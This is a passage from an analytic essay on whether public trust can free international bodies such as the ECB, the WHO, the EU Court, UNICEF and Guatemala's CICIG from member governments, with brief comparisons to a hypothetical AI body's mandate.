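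The ECB had to set one interest rate for very different economies. Suppose it lends at 3 percent. In a country with 1 percent inflation, borrowing really costs 2 percent a year, while in a country with 4 percent inflation, borrowers repay less in real terms than they received. The common rate was too high for Germany, where inflation was low, and Scharpf blames it for the country's long recession from 2001 to 2005. The rate was too low for Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy, so people there borrowed heavily, and property prices soared in some of these countries. When foreign credit dried up in 2008, these economies shrank, tax revenue fell, and lenders began to doubt whether their governments could repay.

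At first voters blamed their national leaders, as they had usually done for European policies. That changed with the rescue loans from 2010. The lenders demanded spending cuts, public-sector layoffs and higher consumption taxes, which deepened the slump. Before Portugal's 2011 election, every party with a chance of governing had to promise to carry out the loan conditions whatever the result. Citizens could now see that the people making the decisions included Merkel, the Commission president José Manuel Barroso and the ECB president Jean-Claude Trichet, none of whom Greek or Portuguese voters could remove.

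The euro crisis damaged the European Central Bank's output legitimacy more than an ordinary recession would have, because it discredited the reason for making the bank independent. In 2006, Scharpf had distinguished output legitimacy from satisfaction with results, so a recession would not necessarily have destroyed it.

Many economists put more weight than Scharpf does on reckless borrowing by the Greek state and poor supervision of banks, and he accepts that Greece partly fits the official account. Throughout the crisis, clear majorities of Greeks also told pollsters that they wanted to keep the euro, which failed output alone does not easily explain. They valued the currency but distrusted the institutions in charge of it, a gap like the one in the Federal Reserve experiments.

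An AI body could have the same problem if its claim to authority depended on a theory about what its systems would deliver. It might follow its mandate exactly and still find, ten years later, that the mandate had helped some members and harmed others. Members with a vote on the mandate could correct it, but people who supported the body only for its results would have no reason to wait for the correction.

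### Trust in the EU and the powers governments refused

Eurobarometer surveys show how far trust fell during the crisis and how long it took to recover.

| Spring survey | Trust the EU | Trust their national government |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 57% | 41% |
| 2013 | 31% | 25% |
| 2025 | 52% | 36% |

The 2025 figures come from face-to-face interviews with 26,368 people (European Commission, 2025). Trust in the EU was then at its highest since 2007, and 52 percent also trusted the Commission. Opinion stayed favourable in the spring 2026 survey, which interviewed 26,415 people in March and April (Eurobarometer, 2026). Pagnoncelli (2026), in *Europeans caught between trust and the need for protection*, reports that average confidence in the EU was rising again. A separate survey for the Parliament that spring found 59 percent satisfied with how democracy works in the EU, equalling the 2022 record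 (Europe Direct, *EU-wide survey*, 2026).

Pagnoncelli, who chairs the polling company Ipsos in Italy, links the rise to the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, instability in the Middle East and higher prices. By this account, people look to the EU for stability in a dangerous world but still find it distant. Such support could fade if the dangers passed or if the EU failed to protect people from them.

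The EU was more trusted than national governments in all three years in the table, including 2013, when trust in both was very low. If this trust could replace governments' consent, the Commission should have gained some power that governments had refused it, but it is hard to find an example. In 2019 the Commission asked governments to give up their tax vetoes in stages, but they kept them. They also kept their foreign policy vetoes after the Conference on the Future of Europe.

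Since 2007, the Commission has gained considerable powers when governments agreed to grant them, regardless of poll results. In 2011, as trust was falling fast, the governments and the Parliament gave it new authority to examine national economies and propose fines for euro countries. Some of these fines take effect unless a qualified majority of governments votes against them. In 2020, all 27 governments agreed to let the Commission borrow up to €750 billion for pandemic recovery, and each country then had to approve this under its own constitutional rules. Both decisions came in emergencies that governments could not handle alone.

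The EU's Court and the ECB have both extended their reach without asking governments first, and neither did so by being popular. The Court built up its authority partly through cases that private litigants brought. The ECB promised in 2012 to buy the bonds of troubled countries if necessary, over the objections of Germany's central bank. More Europeans distrusted the ECB than trusted it at the time, but Merkel quietly accepted the plan. The bank benefited more from the independence that governments had guaranteed it by treaty years earlier than from public trust.

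These cases do not rule out a weaker effect. Governments may find it easier to hand over a power when voters approve, and some proposals may never come up because voters would strongly oppose them. Defence is the place to look for such an effect now. In the spring 2026 survey, 81 percent of respondents favoured a common security and defence policy, and 80 percent wanted more defence cooperation at EU level (Eurobarometer infographic, 2026). Governments had already moved some way in that direction in May 2025, when they approved up to €150 billion in EU loans for buying weapons. The Commission raises the money, but each government decides whether to borrow and what to buy, and any of them can still veto a joint military operation.

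## Did health successes and public campaigns free the WHO from its member states?

The WHO, founded in 1948, is a closer parallel to the health agency with the clinics than the European Commission, whose work is mostly regulation and rarely inspires gratitude. The WHO led the campaign that ended smallpox, a disease that killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and it has appealed to the public several times. But its legal powers are much weaker than the Commission's. Member states meet every May as the World Health Assembly, which chooses the director-general and approves the budget, and governments can ignore most of what the WHO recommends.

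### Smallpox and the frozen budget

In 1959 the Assembly took up a Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox, but the effort got few staff and little money for eight years, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, a history of the African campaign. The WHO was spending at least a fifth of its funds on malaria eradication, which was going badly. D. A. Henderson, the American doctor who ran the smallpox programme, recalls in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that the WHO's own director-general, Marcelino Candau, doubted in 1966 that anyone could eradicate a disease. Members approved the money for an intensified campaign by only two votes, and it began in 1967.

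Countries that had smallpox paid more than two-thirds of the cost of eradicating it between 1967 and 1978, according to *Rethinking malaria*. Henderson, quoted in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, thought most of them spent little more on eradication than they were already spending to control the disease. The WHO added coordination and a better method. Health workers searched for cases, isolated them and vaccinated the people nearby, which took far fewer doses than vaccinating whole populations. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia in October 1977, and the Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

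Eradicating smallpox saved governments a great deal of money. By one estimate, the United States alone spent about $150 million a year on vaccination, quarantine and related costs in the late 1960s, more than the roughly $98 million in international aid that the whole campaign used. But the savings went to national treasuries, and the WHO's regular budget, which members fund through compulsory dues, soon stopped growing.

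Reddy, Mazhar and Lencucha (2018), in *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization*, describe how the World Health Assembly limited member states' dues. In the early 1980s it adopted "zero real growth", which let dues rise only with inflation and exchange rates. In 1993 it moved to "zero nominal growth", which fixed them in dollars, regardless of inflation. At 3 percent annual inflation, a budget fixed in dollars buys about a quarter less after ten years.

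The United States, the largest contributor, also held money back. In 1985 Congress limited American dues to 20 percent of the budget of any UN agency that did not weight budget votes by contribution. The WHO gave every member one vote, and the American share of its budget was 25 percent. In the same years the United States withheld some of its WHO dues, partly because American drug companies opposed the organization's programme on essential medicines.

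The People's Health Movement (2025), a campaigning network, argues that Western governments used the freeze to punish the WHO for decisions they disliked. One was the code that restricts the marketing of breast-milk substitutes. The Assembly adopted it in 1981, a year after celebrating the end of smallpox, and the United States cast the only vote against. Punishment probably partly explains the freeze, but the same governments demanded zero growth from other UN agencies, including some that had no dispute with drug or baby-food companies.

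Dues supplied 62 percent of the WHO's money in 1971, according to *Strengthening the COVID-19 pandemic response, global leadership, and international cooperation*. Reddy and colleagues put the share at 46 percent in 1990 and 21 percent in 2016–17. The WHO's total income still grew because voluntary contributions increased. However, *Flexibly funding WHO?* explains that the WHO can spend dues as it chooses, while donors earmark most voluntary money for particular projects. By the 2010s, 20 contributors supplied three-quarters of the programme budget.

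Smallpox eradication therefore brought the WHO prestige, but not more dues or more authority over its members. The freeze might have been harsher if the campaign had failed, but success was not enough to prevent it. The success did help attract donors for similar campaigns, above all the polio programme that began in 1988. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* notes that Henderson was an early critic of that programme because he feared it would draw effort away from routine immunization and other basic care. *The World Health Organization and the transition from international to global public health* (Brown, Cueto and Fee, 2006) traces how the WHO lost its place as the unquestioned leader of international health between 1948 and 1998. Reddy and colleagues report that Margaret Chan, the director-general from 2007 to 2017, found a case for more funding "hard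 to sell" to parliaments and the public.

### Allies against tobacco

Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, became director-general in 1998 and made tobacco a priority. Public health experts had come to believe that freer trade was spreading cigarettes across borders faster than individual countries could respond, according to *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010*. The WHO's constitution had always allowed the Assembly to adopt treaties, but the Assembly had never used that power.

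Brundtland's staff worked closely with campaigners, who in 1999 formed the Framework Convention Alliance, which grew to more than 200 groups. The alliance briefed delegates from poorer countries that could not afford to send tobacco specialists, and at each session it gave a "Dirty Ashtray" award to the delegation it considered most obstructive. The United States wanted a clause letting countries opt out of parts of the treaty, but dropped the demand shortly before the Assembly adopted the text in May 2003.

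The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control commits governments to measures such as health warnings, smoke-free public places and limits on advertising. More than 180 countries have joined, which makes it the WHO's greatest success as an advocate. But each government had to decide for itself whether to join, and each enforces the rules through its own laws. The United States signed in 2004 but has never ratified the convention. Indonesia, one of the world's largest cigarette markets, has not signed it.

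The campaign was also convenient for governments because it opposed tobacco companies. A health minister could side with the WHO against them, and a finance minister could collect more tax. By contrast, an agency that wants to keep its clinics open against a minister's wishes would be asking campaigners to fight the government itself.

### Travel warnings and criticism of China

The WHO did confront governments during the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease that had appeared in southern China in November 2002. Chinese authorities concealed its extent for months. The international health rules of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and gave the WHO no explicit power to act on unofficial reports or to warn travellers away from a country.

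On 2 April 2003, during the SARS outbreak, the WHO advised people to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and the neighbouring province of Guangdong. Three weeks later it added Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto. Its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, said publicly that China should have let international experts in sooner. In mid-April WHO experts in Beijing told reporters that the city probably had between 100 and 200 cases, when the official count was 37. Within days the government raised the count to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. The WHO was not the only source of pressure, since a retired Chinese army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, had already exposed the cover-up to journalists.

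The WHO came closest to independence from governments during the 2003 SARS epidemic. Its travel warnings worked without government help because travellers cancelled their trips, at great economic cost to the places named. Canada protested, and the WHO lifted its warning about Toronto within a week. Still, most member states had an obvious interest in learning about an epidemic that another country was hiding, and they did not punish the organization.

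In 2005 member states consented to some of the practices the WHO had already begun, and wrote them into the International Health Regulations. The director-general may now declare an international health emergency even if the affected country objects, and the WHO may use unofficial reports. But member states attached conditions. The WHO must first ask the government concerned to verify a report, and the director-general must consult that government and a committee of experts before declaring an emergency. The WHO's travel advice is still not binding.

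Gaining more formal powers did not make the WHO bolder. In January 2020, its leaders praised China's openness about COVID-19 while officials complained in private that Beijing was slow to share data. The Milbank Memorial Fund explains that if the WHO treats a member too harshly, that government may stop cooperating and withdraw its money, which could leave everyone less safe. Good Authority's *Trump wants to review the WHO's actions* gives another example from 2019, when the WHO at first resisted declaring an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, partly to spare the local economy. Brundtland was in the last months of a single term in 2003 and did not need governments to re-elect her, which may have helped her act more boldly.

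### A question outside the mandate

In May 1993, ten years before SARS, the Assembly had also tested the limits of the WHO's powers. It asked the International Court of Justice, or World Court, whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would be breaking international law, given the effects on health and the environment. According to the Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026), the idea came from the World Court Project, a campaign by lawyers, doctors and peace groups. More than three million people signed declarations of support. Thirty-five governments sent the Court written statements, and the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki addressed the judges in person.

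On 8 July 1996, in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice refused by eleven votes to three to answer the WHO's question about the legality of nuclear weapons. A UN agency may ask the Court only about legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities. The judges agreed that the WHO could study what nuclear weapons do to people's health and prepare to treat the victims. But the injuries would be the same whether or not the attack was legal, so the WHO did not need to know whether it was legal to do its work.

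The Court relied on the "principle of speciality". States can act on any subject, but an international organization has only the powers its founders gave it for particular purposes. These can include implied powers, which the treaty does not mention but the organization needs to perform its duties. The judges did not think the WHO's duties required it to rule on the legality of weapons. Other parts of the UN dealt with war and disarmament, and a health agency could not take over their work just because weapons harm health.

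Supporters of the request argued that the Assembly had passed it by the required majority, so the Court should presume it was valid. The judges replied that following the voting rules does not make a decision valid if it lies outside the organization's powers. If a majority of member governments could not extend the WHO's mandate by a vote, public approval could hardly have done so. The same objection would apply to an AI body with a mandate for medical research if its medicines made it popular and it began to regulate military AI on that basis.

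The campaigners had a second route through the UN General Assembly, which may ask the Court about any legal question and had sent it a similar one. The *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2015) shows that the judges agreed by thirteen votes to one to answer it. They found that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but could not decide whether it would be illegal for a state fighting for its survival. Public pressure had helped to bring the question before the Court, but governments had to ask it through a body with the authority to do so.

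### Trust after COVID-19

COVID-19 made the WHO better known than ever. During the pandemic, YouGov surveyed twelve countries for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and found that 62 percent of respondents viewed the WHO favourably and 19 percent unfavourably. Pew Research Center's *International Cooperation Welcomed Across 14 Advanced Economies* found in 2020 that most of the publics surveyed, with the clear exceptions of Japan and South Korea, thought the WHO had handled the pandemic well.

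In a later poll of 36,405 people in 34 countries, 60 percent trusted the WHO, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025). The figure was 69 percent in Sweden and Norway (Euronews, 2025). Trust in international institutions was generally highest in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, and lower in North America, Western Europe, Oceania and the Middle East. In a survey of 16 countries, Edelman (2026) found that 61 percent trusted global health authorities to tell the truth about health, compared with 44 percent for government leaders.

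People can trust the WHO without wanting it to overrule governments. When the Rockefeller Foundation's pollsters made people choose, 46 percent said their country should pursue its own interests even when others disagreed, and 44 percent preferred compromise. The most common view of international cooperation, held by 37 percent, was that it is important but should not override national interests.

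### The American withdrawal

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO and stop paying it. He cited the WHO's handling of the pandemic and the size of the American contribution. The administration announced on 22 January 2026 that the withdrawal was complete.

Americans had a fairly good opinion of the WHO at the time. In April 2024, 25 percent said the country benefited a great deal from membership, about a third said a fair amount, and 38 percent saw little or no benefit, according to Pew Research Center's *4 facts about Americans’ views of the World Health Organization*. *Americans Give Early Trump Foreign Policy Actions Mixed or Negative Reviews* (Silver, Lippert and Prozorovsky, 2025) reports a survey of 3,605 adults two months after the order, in which 52 percent disapproved of leaving and 32 percent approved.

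Approval differed widely by party. Among Republicans and Republican leaners, 58 percent approved of leaving, compared with 8 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Trump was therefore doing what most of his supporters wanted, and the people who objected had mostly voted against him already. The polls also did not measure whether leaving would change anyone's vote.

Withdrawal may itself reduce public support. In experiments in the United States and Argentina, signs that the country would leave the Paris climate agreement weakened support for it, especially among the leader's followers, according to Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* If the same holds for health, the WHO could lose some of its remaining Republican supporters as they get used to the United States being outside the organization.

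The WHO had a better argument from the law than from the polls, but the law gave it hardly any more leverage. Its constitution has no exit clause. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that it had paid its dues. It still owes about $280 million for 2024–25. In February 2026 the WHO's executive board avoided the issue, and only Israel commented on the American departure, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026).

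Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reports that a committee of member states agreed in May to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the debt remains unpaid. The decision treats the United States as still a member, but losing its vote is no threat to a government that has stopped attending. Argentina had also given notice of withdrawal. The Assembly took note of Argentina's letter without accepting or rejecting the departure, and decided that no further action was desirable for now, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*.

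### Who filled the gap?

The financial loss was immediate. The WHO cut its planned core budget for 2026–27 by 21 percent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Its total budget, which includes emergencies and polio, fell by only 9 percent from the previous two years, to $6.2 billion. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026) reports that the WHO eliminated almost 3,000 positions, or 22 percent of its staff, in the first half of 2025. Health Policy Watch puts the layoffs at nearly 25 percent. Other donors were also cutting health aid, so the United States was not responsible for the whole reduction.

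Other governments did more than the public to keep the WHO going. In May 2025 they raised their dues by 20 percent, after a similar rise for the previous budget, and they aim for dues to cover half the budget by 2030. China became the largest payer of dues, although its voluntary giving stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

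The WHO had also tried to raise private money. In March 2020 it helped launch the COVID-19 Solidarity Response Fund, which drew donations from more than 600,000 people, companies and other organizations. The WHO Foundation, a legally separate charity in Geneva, followed two months later. Its managers hoped to raise up to $1 billion in three years.

| Source of money | Period | Approximate amount |
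|---|---|---|
| US government, dues | 2022–23 | $218 million |
| US government, voluntary contributions | 2022–23 | $1,065 million |
| 20 percent rise in dues, if every member paid | 2026–27 | $240 million |
| COVID-19 Solidarity Response Fund | 2020–21 | $250 million |
| WHO Foundation | 2020–23 | $80 million |

The American figures come from *The United States Withdrawal From the World Health Organization*, and the estimate for the rise in dues assumes a US share of 22 percent of the total. Fundraising during the most frightening epidemic in a century brought in less than a fifth of what one government had paid over two ordinary budget years. The WHO Foundation raised less than a tenth of its target. Ordinary people have little reason to think of the WHO as a charity, since it mostly sets standards and advises ministries. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, by contrast, has spent decades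 asking the public for money.

Private money also creates new dependence. Much of the WHO Foundation's income has come from large donors it does not name. In 2021 it accepted about two million Swiss francs from Nestlé, a company that the code on marketing breast-milk substitutes was partly meant to restrain.

### More cooperation without more power

In May 2025, with the United States absent, 124 countries voted for a pandemic agreement and 11 abstained. The agreement sets out how countries should prepare for the next pandemic and share vaccines and drugs. Health Policy Watch's *US Absence Casts Shadow Over ‘Historic’ World Health Assembly* reports that the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the accompanying rise in dues a strong vote of confidence.

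The agreement does not free the WHO from its members. It states that the WHO cannot order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination, or tell countries to change their laws. Governments cannot ratify it until they settle an annex on sharing samples of dangerous germs and the benefits that come from them, and in May 2026 the Assembly extended the talks on that annex. The pandemic led governments to cooperate more, but they deliberately kept these decisions for themselves.

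### Wanting the benefit without the organization

By 1 July 2026, an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda had caused more than 1,400 confirmed cases and 450 deaths. The Rockefeller Foundation's *As Ebola Surges, 3 in 4 Americans Back Restoring U.S. Aid* (2026) reports a June poll of 2,022 likely voters in which 75 percent favoured restoring aid to contain the outbreak, as did 52 percent of Republicans whose main loyalty was to Trump. The pollsters did not ask about rejoining the WHO, and before asking about aid they told people that experts blamed American cuts for the outbreak, which probably raised these figures.

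People can want protection from Ebola without caring which organization provides it, and the Trump administration has used that distinction. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told the 2025 Assembly by video that countries need not accept a "moribund" WHO and could create new institutions, according to The Irish Times' *World Health Organisation forges ahead as US makes its absence felt* (2025). KFF reports that the administration has explored direct agreements with other countries on outbreak information. In July 2026 it released $600 million for Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, while cutting the WHO off from the alliance, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Trump cuts WHO off from Gavi vaccine alliance funding* (2026).

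A government determined to leave the WHO can therefore meet public demand for health work by paying someone else to do it. The health agency's director would be in a stronger position than the WHO, but only as long as no one else can supply the treatment. The people who lose most from the WHO's cuts also have no vote in the United States. Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* reports that the poorest countries warned about the WHO's shrinking technical capacity at the 2026 Assembly. The American government could disregard them without political consequences at home.

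Some US states have sought their own partnerships with the WHO, but they cannot take over the country's membership or dues. Past departures ended when national governments decided to return. Seven Soviet-bloc countries walked out in 1949 and 1950. The WHO refused to accept that they had left, listed them as inactive, and let them return a few years later after they paid part of what they owed.

The timing of elections affected whether the United States left the WHO. Trump first gave notice in July 2020, and withdrawal took a year, so a presidential election came before it could take effect. Joe Biden won, for reasons that had little to do with the WHO's popularity, and cancelled the withdrawal on taking office. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and this time the year passed without a presidential election. By the next one, in November 2028, the WHO will have gone almost four years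 without US government money.

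## How can public support change what a government does?

More Americans opposed leaving the WHO than supported leaving, and the United States left anyway. Other governments have yielded to public opinion, sometimes because ministers feared losing votes. When ministers refuse to yield, voters can remove them, citizens can take them to court, and donors can replace some of the money the government withholds.

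### Politicians who expect trouble

The health agency would do best with a minister who reads the polls and never tries to close the clinics. Thomas Sommerer and Jonas Tallberg looked for this kind of caution in *Effects of Popular Legitimacy on International Organizations* (2026), an experiment on national politicians. Dellmuth and Tallberg report that the politicians took public opinion into account when deciding on an organization's authority and resources. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2020), Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo similarly found that members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to back a hypothetical military strike if they read that the public favoured it.

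A politician risks nothing by answering a researcher's question, but a real decision may upset a coalition partner or a finance minister. The subjects of the Israeli experiment were also told what the public thought, whereas politicians normally have to guess. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) found that American state politicians believed their voters were much more conservative than they were. A minister could close the clinics without realizing how popular they are.

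Sceptics think even a well-informed minister has little to fear. Dellmuth and Tallberg trace this view to Moravcsik and to Robert Dahl, an American theorist of democracy, who argued that citizens take little interest in international organizations and have few ways of holding them to account. If so, states' interests and power decide what happens to these organizations, however high their approval ratings.

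The political scientist V. O. Key offered a partial answer in 1961 with the idea of latent opinion. He argued that politicians worry about what voters would think of an issue if an opponent raised it, even if few are thinking about it now. On this view, the sceptics are probably right about a cut in the agency's budget, which an opposition party would struggle to turn into a campaign. Closing a clinic is riskier because the opposition can find patients who will describe on camera what they have lost.

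Most of Dellmuth and Tallberg's examples of public influence concern voters who wanted international organizations to do less. The EU and the United States shelved their planned trade deal in 2016 after intense opposition in Europe. German voters' dislike of bailouts shaped their government's position in the euro crisis, and lost referendums discouraged governments from attempting another large reform of the EU. A government can satisfy such voters by refusing to sign an agreement, but to satisfy voters who want to save an organization, it has to keep paying and cooperating every year.

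Governments also listen to some voters more than others. Christina Schneider's *The Responsive Union* (2019) shows that governments in EU negotiations take positions that suit politically important voters at home, and defend those positions throughout the talks. The clinics' patients would have more influence if many of them lived in marginal districts than if they lived where the governing party never wins.

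### Hungary's 2026 election

Viktor Orbán governed Hungary for 16 years and spent much of that time in dispute with the EU over corruption and the independence of the courts. He lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won 53 percent of the party-list vote and 141 of the 199 seats. Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 39 percent and 52 seats. Turnout was 79 percent, the highest since the end of communism. The Business Standard's *Orbán's fall* points out that Orbán had shaped the electoral rules to reward the largest party, and in this election they gave Tisza a two-thirds majority.

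Orbán's policies had cost Hungary EU money. In December 2022 the other governments froze €6.3 billion of its regional funding because they thought corruption put the money at risk. The Commission held back billions more until Hungary met conditions such as judicial independence. It released about €10 billion a year later, but Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion at the end of 2024 because it had not met the conditions in time. Tisza promised to get the rest released, according to PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections*. The amount at stake was €16.4 billion (D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026)), or 7 to 8 percent of Hungary's annual output.

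Voters had more pressing concerns than the EU. EUpravo zato's *Peter Magyar, Hungary and the end of an era* gives these figures from polling just before the election:

| Concern | Share of citizens |
|---|---|
| Inflation and the cost of living | 48.6% |
| Corruption | 42.0% |
| Democracy and the rule of law | 35.9% |
| Healthcare | 31.5% |
| Relations with the EU | 29.1% |
| Migration | 23.2% |
| War in Ukraine | 13.9% |

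In a Medián poll taken after the election and reported in Daily News Hungary's *Why Orbán lost*, Hungarians most often named corruption as the reason Fidesz had lost. Paweł Zerka of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says in IntelliNews' *Hungary vote driven by domestic anger but opens door to EU reset* that few people voted on European issues. But he adds that many may have wanted Hungary to become a normal European country again, with less corruption and with EU money to help the economy grow. CER's *What Orbán's departure means for Hungary and for Europe* (2026) goes further, saying the vote looked increasingly like a referendum on EU membership in the last days of the campaign.

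These accounts are hard to separate because the EU had frozen the money over the same corruption that angered voters. The freeze probably helped Tisza by attaching a financial cost to that corruption and by weakening an economy that grew only 0.4 percent in 2025, but it is unlikely to have decided the election. Orbán had won 54 percent of the vote in April 2022, when the EU was already withholding Hungary's share of its pandemic recovery money. The main difference four years later was that Hungarians were worse off and had a credible alternative to him.

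Hungary's poorest voters mostly stayed with Fidesz. *The Dependence Paradox* (Messing and Durst, 2026) discusses two common explanations: that these voters hear little except pro-government media, and that they depend on local patrons for work and favours. The health agency's patients could likewise keep supporting the government if they are poor and the mayor controls their jobs.

The EU's pressure also depended on governments. Freezing the regional funds required the votes of at least 15 member states representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Orbán had leverage too, and his veto of a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine dominated the campaign, according to European Movement Ireland. Officials of international organizations seem to agree that money moves governments. Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024), in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, surveyed more than 900 officials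 from 35 organizations. The officials expected governments to obey more often if the organization could impose material penalties and not just damage their reputation, and also if all members had a fair part in its decisions. The survey did not measure whether governments actually obeyed.

A health agency could hardly copy the EU's method, because instead of freezing funds it would have to withhold medicine. The EU also gained a government in Budapest that was friendlier but not obedient. In *The Desire for Change Swept Away the Orbán Regime*, Political Capital expected Tisza, Magyar's party, to pick symbolic fights with the EU, partly to rebut Fidesz's claim that it was a puppet of Brussels. Petrov (2026) notes in *Hungary Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* that the new government had a deal on the funds by October.

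### Citizens who go to court

The private litigants who helped the EU's Court of Justice build its authority reached the Court through national judges. Under the EEC's founding treaty of 1957, a national judge who is unsure what European law means can pause a case and ask the Court. The Court interprets the law, and the national judge then decides the case.

Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch haulage firm, used this procedure to fight a customs charge on chemicals from West Germany. The Netherlands had raised the duty from 3 to 8 percent, which the firm said the treaty forbade. The Dutch, Belgian and West German governments all argued that a private company could not rely on the treaty in this way. In 1963 the Court ruled that it could. A year later, the Court added that European law overrides any conflicting national law, in a case that began when the Milan lawyer Flaminio Costa refused to pay a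 small electricity bill.

*Europe Before the Court* (Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli, 1993) explains why these rulings took hold. The Court gave several groups a selfish reason to use European law. Companies could escape costly national rules, lawyers gained a new field of business, and junior judges gained the power to set aside acts of their own parliaments. The technical language of law also hid the political stakes, so ministers were slow to notice how much they had lost.

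Karen Alter, another American political scientist, put more weight on rivalry between courts. A lower-court judge could use an answer from the Court in Luxembourg to get round a higher court at home. Once national judges applied European law, a government that wanted to ignore the Court had to defy its own country's judges. In *Who Are the "Masters of the Treaty"?* (1998), Alter added that governments could not easily reverse the Court's rulings by changing the treaty, because every member had to agree and some usually liked the result.

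To achieve this, the Court needed litigants with something to gain and national judges whose orders governments obeyed. It did not need the public to care. In surveys in the early 1990s, Gibson and Caldeira found that the Court had little diffuse support.

The Court has also taken governments' views into account. *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints* (Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla, 2008) found that it was less likely to rule against a government when other governments had sided with that government in the case. National courts can also resist. France's highest administrative court accepted only in 1989 that European law overrode later French laws, and in 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the EU Court had exceeded its powers in a case about the European Central Bank's bond purchases.

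Poland's constitutional court, which the governing party had filled with its allies, ruled in 2021 that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution. That year the EU Court fined Poland €1 million a day in a dispute over how judges were disciplined. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. The EU can now collect the fines that Scharpf thought uncollectable in 2007, at least from countries to which it owes money.

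The tribunal of the Southern African Development Community gave private litigants similar access but lacked the cooperation of judges in Zimbabwe. In 2008 it ruled that Zimbabwe had illegally seized land from white farmers. Zimbabwe's government rejected the judgment, and its High Court refused to enforce it. The region's leaders suspended the tribunal in 2010 and later agreed to close it to private litigants.

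Patients can sometimes use their own country's courts instead of an international one. South Africa's government restricted nevirapine, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby, to a few pilot sites, although the manufacturer had offered to supply it free for five years. The Treatment Action Campaign, a patients' movement, sued under the country's constitution, which guarantees access to health care. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to lift the restriction, and the drug became widely available. The health agency's patients could bring a similar case if their country's law included such a right and its government would obey the ruling. But the South African judges were ordering public hospitals to offer a treatment, whereas judges usually let ministers decide whether a foreign organization may stay in the country.

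### Donations from the public

UNICEF has gone further than almost any other international organization in raising money from ordinary people. It collects no compulsory dues. More than thirty national committees, independent charities based mostly in rich countries, raise about a third of its income from companies, foundations and several million individual donors. The committees also give UNICEF local supporters who can lobby their own governments more easily than an office in New York could.

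An organization might raise more money by showing donors that it deserves their trust. Chang, Heinzel and Nielson tested this idea in *The Financial Consequences of International Organization Legitimacy*, using Facebook advertisements in Brazil, Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom over two weeks from 21 December 2022. This early version of their study covers 20.8 million users. Some users saw a plain request to give to children in need. Others were asked to give to UNICEF and told that it was transparent and independently evaluated, that it had a record of delivering food, or that it existed to help children. Parallel advertisements asked for donations to Save the Children, a private charity.

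No statement about UNICEF attracted more clicks than the plain request, and in every country except India at least one attracted significantly fewer. The results for Save the Children were no better. The wording may explain part of this, because the plain request mentioned children in need while the others called UNICEF "a multilateral organization". The researchers counted clicks on a donation link rather than donations, and only 33,474 people clicked, or about one in 620. People evidently respond more to children in need than to descriptions of the institution, so the health agency should write about its patients in its appeals and describe its governance reforms in its annual report.

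Private income protects an organization if a government stops funding it, but not if a government bars its staff from the country. In 2021, during the war in its Tigray region, Ethiopia expelled seven senior UN officials, including the head of UNICEF's office in the country. UNICEF's millions of donors in Europe, America and Japan had no say in the decision.

### Guatemala's anti-corruption commission

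A Guatemalan president closed an international commission even though it had public support, results, sympathetic judges and foreign money. Guatemala and the UN agreed in 2006 to create the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG). Criminal networks had infiltrated the police, the courts and the customs service, and the state solved very few murders. CICIG's foreign investigators worked alongside Guatemalan prosecutors, and the United States and European governments provided most of the funding. The commission's mandate usually lasted two years at a time, and Guatemala's government had to request each extension.

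By its own count, CICIG helped identify more than 70 criminal networks and win about 400 convictions. The International Crisis Group (2018), in *Saving Guatemala's Fight Against Crime and Impunity*, compared Guatemala with similar countries and estimated that CICIG helped prevent more than 4,500 murders in ten years. That estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison countries, but the murder rate did fall steeply.

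In 2015 public support worked almost exactly as the health agency's director hopes. President Otto Pérez Molina had been reluctant to extend CICIG's mandate. In April, CICIG and the prosecutors exposed a ring of officials who took bribes to lower import duties, and a week later the president asked for an extension. Weekly protests filled the capital's main square, and the vice-president resigned in May. In September congress stripped Pérez Molina of immunity, and he resigned and went to jail.

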